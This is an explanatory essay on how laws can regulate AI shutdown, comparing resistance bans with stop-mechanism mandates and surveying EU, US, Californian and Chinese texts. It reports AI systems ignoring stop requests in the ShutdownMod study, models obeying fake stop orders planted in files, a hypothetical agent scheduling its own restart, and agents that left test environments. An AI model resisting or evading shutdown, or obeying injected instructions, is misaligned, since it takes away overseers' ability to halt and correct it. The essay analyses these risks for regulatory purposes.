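# Outcome-based and means-based regulation of AI shutdown

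## What is the difference between a rule about results and a rule about means?

A resistance ban is a law under which an AI system must not prevent, delay or undo an authorised attempt to stop it. A stop-mechanism mandate requires the company that builds or runs an AI system to have a working way to halt it. Both are meant to ensure that people can stop AI systems. The ban sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it, while the mandate requires the company to have a stop mechanism in place. Both laws put the duty on the company, because a court cannot fine software.

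A lawmaker might prefer the ban because it addresses the conduct that people worry about, and because engineers have not settled on a technique for making a capable system accept being stopped, so a statute that named one could soon be out of date. The practical case for the mandate is that an inspector can check a stop mechanism, and a good one also halts a system that is broken but not resisting. So far lawmakers have tended to talk about devices. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt dangerous machines, quotes the EU AI Act's phrase "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and notes that a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act.

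### What people mean by shutting down an AI system

Shutdown can mean at least four different acts. The smallest is stopping one running copy of a model, such as an agent (a model that carries out many-step tasks with software tools) working on one customer's code, while other copies keep running.

A company can also withdraw a whole hosted service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. Anthropic controlled access to the models and did not have to overcome any resistance from them.

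Stopping a training run halts the computation that produces a model before the model is finished, but it does not affect models already in use. Copies may also exist on hardware that the developer does not control, either because the developer published the model's files or because the copies spread some other way. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down a system confined to data centres as fairly straightforward technically, and shutting down one that has spread across personal computers as much harder. Even a successful shutdown can come too late, because other people and systems may already have acted on the machine's output. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point against relying on a simple off switch.

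A stop mechanism is the technical and organisational arrangement by which people halt a system, so it includes the staff and their authority as well as the switch. Perez illustrates this with an escalator accident in a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Nothing suggests that the button was faulty. A mechanism should also bring the system to a safe state, in which neither the system nor anything it was controlling does further harm. An agent that stops on command halfway through rewriting a company's database may still leave the data in a mess.

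Shutdown resistance is conduct by an AI system that prevents, delays or undoes an authorised attempt to stop it, whatever the cause. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) helps show that each part of this definition matters in practice. The researchers inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and asked seven AI models to respond. The models could stop, postpone, refuse or check the request's signature.

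On two sets of standard programming tasks, most of the non-compliant responses contained no formal refusal or postponement, and the model just issued its next command. A definition that covered only open refusal would therefore miss most of the non-compliance on those tasks. Motive is no better a guide. One model, told that it had used 95% of its budget and must terminate, replied that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", which reads more like a misunderstanding than defiance. The rule also has to keep the word "authorised", because obeying a forged order is a failure too, and a badly drafted ban could encourage it. In a separate run without signature checks, the experimenters planted fake stop requests in files that the models read during their tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 of them.

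### Four kinds of rule

Regulators of factories, cars and pipelines have long had to choose between rules about results and rules about means. A useful guide to their options is *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering. The report sorts rules by two questions.

One question is whether the rule requires an action (a means) or a result (an end). The other is whether it works at the micro or macro level. A micro-level rule targets one contributor to a harm, or one step on the way to it. A macro-level rule directs the firm's attention to the harm itself. In *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the scheme, the committee illustrates the second question with cars. US safety regulators address road deaths through separate standards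 for lights, brakes, stability and so on. When they regulate fuel economy, they ignore engine size and weight and set an average that each maker's whole fleet has to reach.

The two questions together give four categories. A **means rule** falls in the micro-means category and requires a particular device, design or action. The committee's examples are installing a particular type of valve, building a pipeline from a specified grade of steel, putting up a hazard sign in set colours and inspecting equipment at fixed intervals. Lawyers also call these rules design, specification or prescriptive standards.

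The **outcome rule**, or performance standard, in the micro-ends box sets a result to reach or avoid and leaves the method to the firm. For example, a factory must keep its sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit, an electrical component must pass a test for shock resistance, or a building's owner must show that all its occupants can get out within a set time. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make a house's walls solid by whatever method.

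A modern outcome rule needs three parts. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), following Hemenway, lists them as a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers, and a test of whether the firm has met it. "The system must not resist shutdown" is only a requirement, so it still needs a criterion and a test.

**Management rules** fall in the macro-means box. They require a firm to analyse its own hazards, write a plan, carry it out and keep it up to date. They do not specify which valve to buy or what accident rate to achieve. The reasoning is that the firm knows its own plant better than the regulator does.

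The macro-ends box contains the **general duty**, a broad obligation to avoid the final harm, which authorities enforce mostly after something has gone wrong. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure people. The National Academies committee puts liability for oil spills in the same box. A general duty can still change behaviour in advance. The committee observes that maintenance staff put out wet-floor signs because they fear the consequences if somebody slips.

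### One shutdown aim, written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent harm from AI agents that keep running after their operators have tried to stop them. Each box gives a different law. The figures are invented.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** (one step on the way to the harm) | Install a control, on a machine the agent cannot reach, that cuts the agent's computing power and network access. Test it monthly. | The agent must stop within 30 seconds of an authorised request in at least 999 of 1,000 test trials. |
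| **Macro** (the harm itself) | Study how the agent could go on acting after a stop order. Write a plan for halting it, rehearse the plan and revise it every year. | Do not let the agent cause serious harm because nobody could stop it. Pay for the harm if it does. |

The ban on resistance belongs at the top right. It is a micro-level rule, though it sounds sweeping, because resistance is only one step in the chain of events that leads to harm. An agent that always stops when told can still do a lot of damage before anyone tells it to stop.

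The stop-mechanism mandate is harder to place. The version at the top left specifies a device. But a legislature could instead require that the company be able to halt the agent within 30 seconds, without specifying how. That capability requirement closely resembles the committee's example of a rule that people must be able to evacuate a building in a designated time, which the committee classifies under ends. So some stop-mechanism mandates are effectively outcome rules.

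A capability requirement covers whether the company can stop the agent, while a resistance ban covers how the agent behaves. Suppose a company must be able to stop its agent within 30 seconds. If the agent ignores a stop request and the operator cuts the power within that time, the company has met the capability requirement but broken the ban, because the agent's conduct delayed the stop.

### A spectrum, and a trap

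Few real rules are purely about results or purely about means. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarised a 2002 workshop of officials and researchers who preferred to think of performance and design standards as the ends of a spectrum, with firms having less freedom to choose as rules get closer to design standards. One of their examples is a rule about vegetation beside a railway line. It might require that the vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both versions are outcome rules, but the first leaves the railway and the inspector far more room for judgement.

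A performance standard can be extremely vague. Montgomery and colleagues report that one of them often heard a joke at the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest one is "Be safe." A rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark would let a carmaker replace headlights with infrared equipment if that one day became cheaper, but a rule requiring lights would not. They make this point in reply to a 1988 court opinion, which remarked that the two rules are not very different.

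Rules about means also vary in how much choice they leave firms. An order to use "monitoring technology" leaves more choice than an order to fit one type of sensor. A regulator can add an equivalency clause, which lets a firm substitute another method if it proves that the method works equally well.

An outcome rule can work like a means rule if only one method can satisfy it. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from engines by nearly 90 percent. The limit was formally a performance standard, but most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else then available could meet it. The National Academies committee concluded that, in the short term, such a rule constrains firms just as much as an order to fit the device. In *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, Bennear and Coglianese quote the White House Office of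 Management and Budget's view that calling such a rule a performance standard is "misleading and inappropriate".

Some difference remains over time, because a firm under the outcome rule can adopt a better technique as soon as one appears, whereas a firm under the means rule must wait for a waiver or an amendment. How much flexibility a ban on shutdown resistance gives AI developers therefore depends on how many ways there are to pass the test. If only one training method works, the ban in effect requires that method until another is found. If none works reliably at the required level, the ban keeps the system off the market, which the legislature may or may not have intended.

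### Why the usual labels mislead

Most debate about regulation uses the terms "prescriptive" and "performance-based". The National Academies committee was asked to compare rules under those labels but ended up avoiding them. People use the terms inconsistently, and the terms imply a judgment, since "prescriptive" sounds rigid and "performance-based" sounds modern.

Management rules cause the worst confusion. They require firms to take actions, such as analysing, planning and auditing, but do not require any particular result, so a firm can comply fully and still have the accident the rule is meant to prevent. Officials often describe these rules as performance-based, apparently because they give firms latitude. The committee's own list of common labels puts "performance-based regulation" under both micro-ends and macro-means.

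Writing on AI uses "performance-based" even more broadly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that principle-based regulation has also been called performance-based. Its sample principle, that frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) should be "safe and secure", is close to a general duty. So if a minister promises "performance-based" shutdown rules, the bill could contain a stopping test with a pass mark, a duty to file a shutdown plan, or only a general duty to be safe.

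### The official American preference

US policy has favoured performance standards for decades. Federal agencies broadly agreed on their merits by 1980, according to Montgomery and colleagues. In 1993 President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 directed each agency, to the extent feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". A 2003 White House circular on regulatory analysis described performance standards as generally superior to design standards, and President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011) repeated the 1993 instruction. A February 2025 order amended the 1993 order but kept the instruction, which remains in the consolidated text, *EO12866 amended by EO14215*.

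The preference binds agencies but not Congress or state legislatures, which can write any kind of shutdown law, and the phrase "to the extent feasible" gives even agencies some room to depart from it. It also rests more on the economic argument that firms will find the cheapest way to reach a target than on evidence. Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared uniform performance standards with means rules on the same problem. Agencies still write design standards. Montgomery and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that such rules are easier to monitor and enforce, and that some businesses lobby for them because they stand to gain.

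## Which kind of rule do today's AI shutdown laws and proposals use?

Most AI shutdown laws and proposals would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems. Others require companies to write safety plans, or would let officials order a halt. No law in force in the EU, the United States or China bans shutdown resistance as such. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* (MyJoyOnline, July 2026) reported that American AI companies were not required to keep a way of shutting their models off.

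### The EU's stop button

The best-known shutdown clause is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety part in certain regulated products. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and have it "come to a halt in a safe state".

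The clause combines a means with a result. It names a device but also allows similar procedures, so a provider can use a software command instead of a physical button. The result, a safe state, is probably harder to achieve. If an overseer stops an AI system that runs a pumping station and the valves stay open, the provider may be in breach even though the button worked. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

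The stop-button clause was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed the clause to December 2, 2027 for those uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the clause is law, but no provider has to comply with it yet.

### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

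American drafters have mostly not required a specific shutdown mechanism, such as a button. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as CBS News put it in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would have needed this capability before training began and would have had to write down the conditions for using it, but the bill did not specify how to build it. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*.

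The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), numbered H.R. 9917, takes a similar approach at federal level and in more detail. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. The bill would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, to write a binding rule within 90 days. The rule would make each covered company "maintain a technical capability" to do the following:

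- stop inference, meaning stop the model from running and producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The duty applies only to a company that operates the system and offers it to others, for instance through a hosted service. The computing power used to develop the system must also cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' income. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary would update the definitions every year, so these tests could change without a new Act of Congress.

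The bill tells the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as the ability to reduce a system's computing power or disable individual capabilities, but the final rule might leave them out. Press summaries have made the duty sound wider. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, for example, lists both measures among the things companies would have to be able to do.

The bill would also give the Secretary an emergency power to order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency notes that the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make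 up a trained model), warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't respond within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, fines would reach $500 million after 25 days, which is also the amount of revenue that brings a company under the bill.

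### How the Kill Switch Act treats resistance

The bill's list of covered incidents does include shutdown resistance. It begins with "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered system, and also includes cases where a system hides its capabilities or actions from a shutdown mechanism. Behaviour during structured testing does not count as a covered incident.

But the bill does not make resistance an offence. Suppose a covered company tells an agent to stop, but the agent has already scheduled a task that restarts it. Staff notice an hour later and cut off its computing power. The company would have 15 days to report the incident, and the Secretary could issue an order. The company would owe nothing for what the agent did, but it could owe up to $2 million a day if it failed to report and up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed the order.

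If staff find that they cannot stop the agent at all, however, the company is in violation because it lacks a capability that the rule requires it to maintain. The bill would still excuse a technical defect that the company corrected within 30 days of discovering it. Under a resistance ban, the company would already have been in breach when the agent restarted itself.

### The other federal bills

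Two bills from September 2026 share the name AI Emergency Button Act. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said his version would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16 he tried to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, as A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the House bill on September 24, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

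Politicians use "kill switch" for anything from a physical cut-off to a procedure for withdrawing a hosted service, so Kennedy's description doesn't settle which type of rule the bill uses. Despite its title, the bill contains a capability requirement if a company can comply using any method that works, but it becomes a means rule if the law or a regulator specifies the switch.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to publish standards, guidelines and best practices for AI agents, but it would not require companies to do anything. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Axios first reported the bill on September 3 in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), and ITPro dates its introduction to September 15. WLRN, in *With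 doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), lists the subjects as tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring their actions and deciding whether those actions are accepted uses. The bill is none of the four types of rule, though the guidelines might later supply the detail for a binding one.

Some federal proposals focus on who may order a halt. WLRN reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July. The bill would combine audits and assessments with a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". On November 19, three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, it would require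 safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let officials stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger".

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by late November 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### California tries again

On September 18, 2026, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed, issuing an executive order that told two state agencies, the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, to recommend changes in state law by November 16. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the reversal to public alarm and to recent incidents in which companies' AI agents had left their test environments and attacked outside systems. The order did not require any company to install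 a shutoff. It directed the agencies to consider whether a legal requirement for one, with ongoing independent checks that it worked, would be technically feasible and effective (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom presented it two days later. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in emergencies. The governor's announcement, reprinted by Random Length News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes the duty as developing "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down.

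The two descriptions point to different types of rule. A duty to demonstrate an ability is an outcome rule with a test, which the company fails if the model keeps running. A duty to have a protocol is a management rule, which a company could satisfy with a document. How much the word "verified" reduces this difference depends on whether the verifier watches a real shutdown or only reads the protocol.

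Under the report's proposal, independent organisations licensed by the state would do this work. They would turn state standards into testing procedures and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. CalMatters adds that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous of the AI evaluation organisation METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

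State officials would also gain the power to order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. California's officials could act on a threat, whereas the federal Kill Switch Act requires a finding that an incident has already occurred.

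None of this is binding. California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7, and Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect intends to start working with them on the recommendations in January.

### Texts about what the AI system does

Several texts address an AI system's own conduct. The binding ones turn it into a matter for planning and reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a management rule. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Governor of California, 2025). The risks covered must include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model circumventing oversight mechanisms when its developer uses it internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish its framework,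 follow it or report incidents, but not merely because its model resists a shutdown.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, works much the same way. Companies that make the most capable models and sign its safety chapter must assess four specified risks, including loss of control, in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They must also set their own acceptable levels of risk and stay within them. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to assess and reduce such risks. The Act separately allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Its list of prohibited practices, in Article 5, does not include shutdown resistance.

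The closest wording to a conduct ban comes from China, in a much narrower setting. In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for humanlike AI services. The draft required services offering emotional companionship to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and barred them from obstructing the user's exit. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm. The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft's exit clause was an outcome rule about the AI service's behaviour, because it set a result and left the method open. But it covered a user leaving a conversation, not an operator halting an agent or withdrawing a model. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, sets the broader aim of keeping AI under human control, but it is guidance.

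Advocates of international "red lines" propose prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed at its launch in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include a "termination principle", which would prohibit developing AI systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control. The idea comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society text, which would require an institution to terminate its system once human control is no longer possible.

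The termination principle is closer to a capability requirement than to a resistance ban, although it is worded as a prohibition. Compliance depends on whether people can terminate the system, so a model that repeatedly tried and failed to avoid shutdown would comply. A perfectly obedient model could violate the principle if its developer had published its files, because nobody could then terminate every copy.

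A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability or are capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Building such a system would break the law even if it stopped whenever instructed.

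### The texts side by side

| Text | Operative words or duty | Who must comply | What would be a breach | Status, December 2026 | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | "'stop' button or a similar procedure"; "safe state" | Providers of high-risk systems | Overseers cannot interrupt the system, or it halts unsafely | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Means rule with an open alternative, plus an outcome |
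| SB 1047 (California) | "promptly enact a full shutdown" | Developers of very expensive models | Training a model without the capability | Vetoed, 2024 | Capability requirement (outcome) |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | "maintain a technical capability" | Companies passing the cost and revenue tests | Lacking the capability, not reporting, disobeying an order | Introduced, not enacted | Capability requirement (outcome), plus order power |
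| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate version) | Advanced models must have a "kill switch" | Companies selling them in the US | Selling without a switch | Fast-track blocked, not enacted | Means or outcome, depending on the definition |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Publish standards for AI agents | NIST | None by companies | Introduced, not enacted | None of the four |
| California executive order | Study a required, independently checked shutoff | Two state agencies | None by companies | Recommendations delivered | None of the four |
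| California recommendations | Demonstrate the ability to shut down; "verified" protocols | Large developers | Failing the demonstration, or having no verified protocol | Not binding | Outcome and management, plus order power |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a risk framework | Large frontier developers | Not publishing, reporting or following it | In force | Management |
| EU code of practice | Assess and limit loss of control | Signatory companies | Skipping the work or exceeding declared risk levels | Voluntary, in use | Management |
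| Chinese companion-AI rules (draft text) | Do not obstruct a user's exit | Providers of companion services | Service hinders a user who wants to leave | Final rules in force since July 2026 | Outcome, about conduct |
| Termination principle | Ban systems that people cannot "immediately terminate" | States, and developers through them | Building such a system | Proposal | Capability requirement (outcome) |
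| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence | AI developers | Building it | Proposed, not enacted | Outcome, about capability |

### Why the split between results and means is not clean

None of these texts clearly requires one particular device. The test for whether a rule requires a device or only a capability is whether a company that can reliably stop its system could still be in breach. If a rule required a physical cut-off in every data centre, a company without them would be in breach even if it had another reliable way to stop its system. Under H.R. 9917, any working method would comply as long as the company had all the listed abilities, so the bill is an outcome rule about the shutdown mechanism.

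Article 14 of the EU AI Act falls between outcome-based and means-based rules. It leaves the design fairly open but requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it. Suppose a hospital's staff can halt such a system only by phoning the provider's engineers, who always stop it within a minute. The provider may still be in breach, because the staff can't interrupt the system themselves. H.R. 9917, by contrast, leaves control with the company.

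Regulators can also change a rule's type after a law passes. SB 1047 gave no number for "promptly", and H.R. 9917 sets no time limit or test for the shutdown capability. Homeland Security would have to supply those in its rule, where it could also require specific equipment. The bill also requires the department to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Companies might all follow these standards to avoid arguments with inspectors. The duty would then work much like a means rule even though it leaves the method open, as the engine emissions limit did when only catalytic converters could meet it.

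H.R. 9917 also covers both harm and steps towards it. Its list of covered incidents would include an agent that ignores a stop request for a minute while it finishes formatting a spreadsheet, and one that destroys $100 million of customer records without resisting shutdown. The company would have to report either incident within 15 days, whereas a ban on resistance would penalise it only for the first.

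## What has to be true for each kind of rule to work?

Most of the shutdown laws and proposals so far would require a way of stopping AI systems, and none would simply ban systems from resisting shutdown. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which examines American rules on food safety, chemical accidents and toxic chemicals, suggests when each approach is likely to work. An outcome rule needs a result that the regulator can measure, and a means rule needs firms similar enough for one method to suit them all. Management rules are for cases where neither condition holds. Firms also need a reason to obey any kind of rule, which depends largely on how likely the regulator is to catch a breach and how severe the consequences are.

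### What the regulator has to find out

Coglianese and Lazer begin by imagining a government that can write, check and enforce rules at no cost. It could use any kind of rule, even a means rule detailed enough for every factory and revised whenever technology changed. Real governments have limited staff and usually know less than firms about how to prevent a particular harm. Firms have little reason to share what they know or to use it for the public's benefit. The choice between rules therefore depends on what each one requires the government to find out.

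Under an outcome rule, the government has to find out how well each firm achieves the required result. It can sometimes measure this indirectly. For example, it can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from inputs such as fuel instead of putting a detector in the chimney. But the indirect measure has to track the result closely.

Under a means rule, the government has to find a method that works for nearly every firm. This is easier when most firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes little. If firms differ, one method will cost some of them too much and do too little at others. If the technology changes, the rule can keep firms using an old method.

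| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Outcome rule or means rule | Outcome rule |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Means rule | Management rule |

The table shows which rules could work, other things being equal. Where both an outcome rule and a means rule could work, Coglianese and Lazer expect the outcome rule to be generally cheaper, because each firm can choose its own method. Where neither could work, a management rule might, but only if the government can make firms plan seriously and carry out their plans.

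AI training methods belong in the right-hand column because they differ between developers and change often. But cutting off a server's power or network connection works much the same way in any data centre, so firms may be alike enough for a rule about stop mechanisms even if their models are very different.

### The problem, the industry and the regulator

The National Academies committee said the choice of rule depends on the nature of the problem, the characteristics of the industry and the capabilities of the regulator. It warned against general lists of each rule's advantages, because the same rule can work well in one setting and badly in another.

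Pipeline regulation shows how the choice of rule depends on the problem. Steel pipes corrode from the outside, and engineers trust a low-voltage electric current to prevent this, so US and Canadian regulators require it. Pipes can also split under too much pressure, but the risk depends on the type of steel, the wall thickness and how the pipe was made, so US regulators supply a formula for the maximum safe pressure and let designers choose the combination. Pipes also break when people dig into them. Every US operator must use a call-before-you-dig system, but it must also write its own damage-prevention plan, because the danger depends on whether a pipe runs under a remote field or a housing estate.

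Shutdown can fail because a stop control is broken, an operator hesitates, or an agent restarts itself. A required monthly test would probably catch the broken control but do nothing about the hesitant operator.

The industry matters partly because some firms already want what the regulator wants. An airline whose planes keep crashing will lose its customers. Firm size also matters. Larger US pipeline operators tended to prefer the flexibility of planning requirements, but when regulators extended those requirements to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they had too few engineers to comply and preferred specific instructions. The AI Kill Switch Act would largely avoid this problem because it would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system.

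The rule that is best on paper may need more inspectors than the regulator has. The US offshore oil and gas regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. Using standard checklists, they can carry out more than 20,000 inspections a year, or about 160 each. By contrast, Canada's energy regulator reported that a single audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year with its existing staff.

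Hiring outside auditors only partly makes up for a regulator's lack of expertise. The US offshore regulator required operators to hire independent auditors, but it still needed enough expertise to judge them. California would face the same difficulty if it licensed independent organisations to test AI shutdowns, as its agencies recommend.

### Why one outcome rule can work better than another

Outcome rules differ, so evidence that one worked doesn't settle whether another will. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists six ways they vary. The three that matter most for shutdown are whether the regulator measures performance or predicts it, how close the required result is to the harm, and who has to prove compliance.

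A monitor can measure a smokestack's emissions continuously, but nobody can measure a nuclear plant's rate of meltdowns that way, so regulators rely on computer simulations. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarised thought rules based on such predictions were harder to implement. To predict whether people will survive a fire in a building, for example, a modeller has to assume how they will react to the alarm and decide what temperature is acceptable. A firm can choose assumptions that make its design look safer without quite lying, which one participant called "legitimate self-delusion". The prediction may also no longer hold if the building is later used for something else.

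A shutdown test before release measures whether an AI system stops during the test. The regulator then uses the result to predict how the system will behave later, on different tasks and with different users.

The required result can also be close to the final harm or far from it. A rule that aircraft must not crash addresses the harm directly but gives an inspector little to check before an accident. A rule that engines must be powerful enough to reach cruising altitude quickly is easier to check, though a plane with excellent engines can still crash. The National Academies committee warns of the "streetlight effect", named after the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because that is where the light is. A regulator may choose a quantity because it is easy to measure, such as the number of seconds an agent takes to stop, but an agent that stops quickly may still leave its work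 in an unsafe state.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a law allows an agent to ignore at most one stop request in 1,000, and the regulator runs 100 independent trials. An agent that ignores five requests in 1,000 still has about a 61% chance of passing all 100. If the regulator has to prove a breach, this agent will probably stay on the market. If the company has to prove compliance, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that its agent is within the limit. This agent would almost certainly ignore a request before then.

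### When it pays a firm to obey

Suppose a firm cares only about money. It will obey a rule if the penalty it expects for breaking the rule is larger than the gain:

*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. Coglianese and Lazer use a version of this reasoning, citing a 1968 model by the economist Gary Becker. They conclude that the government can raise the expected penalty by detecting more breaches or by punishing them more heavily.

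If a breach earns a firm $10,000 and the regulator detects 1% of such breaches, the fine has to exceed $1,000,000 to deter the firm. At a detection rate of 10%, the threshold falls to $100,000, and at 90% it is about $11,100. But a firm with $200,000 in assets cannot pay a $1,000,000 fine, so its owners have little reason to care about the part above $200,000.

Whether the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act would deter a company depends on how likely regulators are to detect a violation. If a company saved $50 million by not building the required ability to stop its system, and regulators had a 5% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. At the bill's usual maximum of $2 million a day, that would take more than 500 days of fines. With a 50% chance of detection, it would take just over 50 days.

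Violations of a stop-mechanism mandate are probably easier to detect than violations of a ban on shutdown resistance. An inspector who asks for a demonstration will probably notice if a company has no working stop mechanism, but an AI system may resist shutdown only in unusual circumstances that the inspector never sees. If so, the ban needs a much larger penalty than the mandate to be an equal deterrent to a company with the same amount to gain from breaking the rule.

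The formula also assumes that the firm knows whether it is breaking the rule. A developer may not know whether its model would resist shutdown, and a badly designed penalty can discourage it from finding out. Coglianese and Lazer show this with the example of a firm deciding whether to study its own hazards. The study has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million, so it is worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that.

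Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that costs $2 million to fix, and the government can force the firm to fix it. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not do it. An AI company that had to fix every sign of shutdown resistance it found, but did not have to test for any, would have the same incentive not to test.

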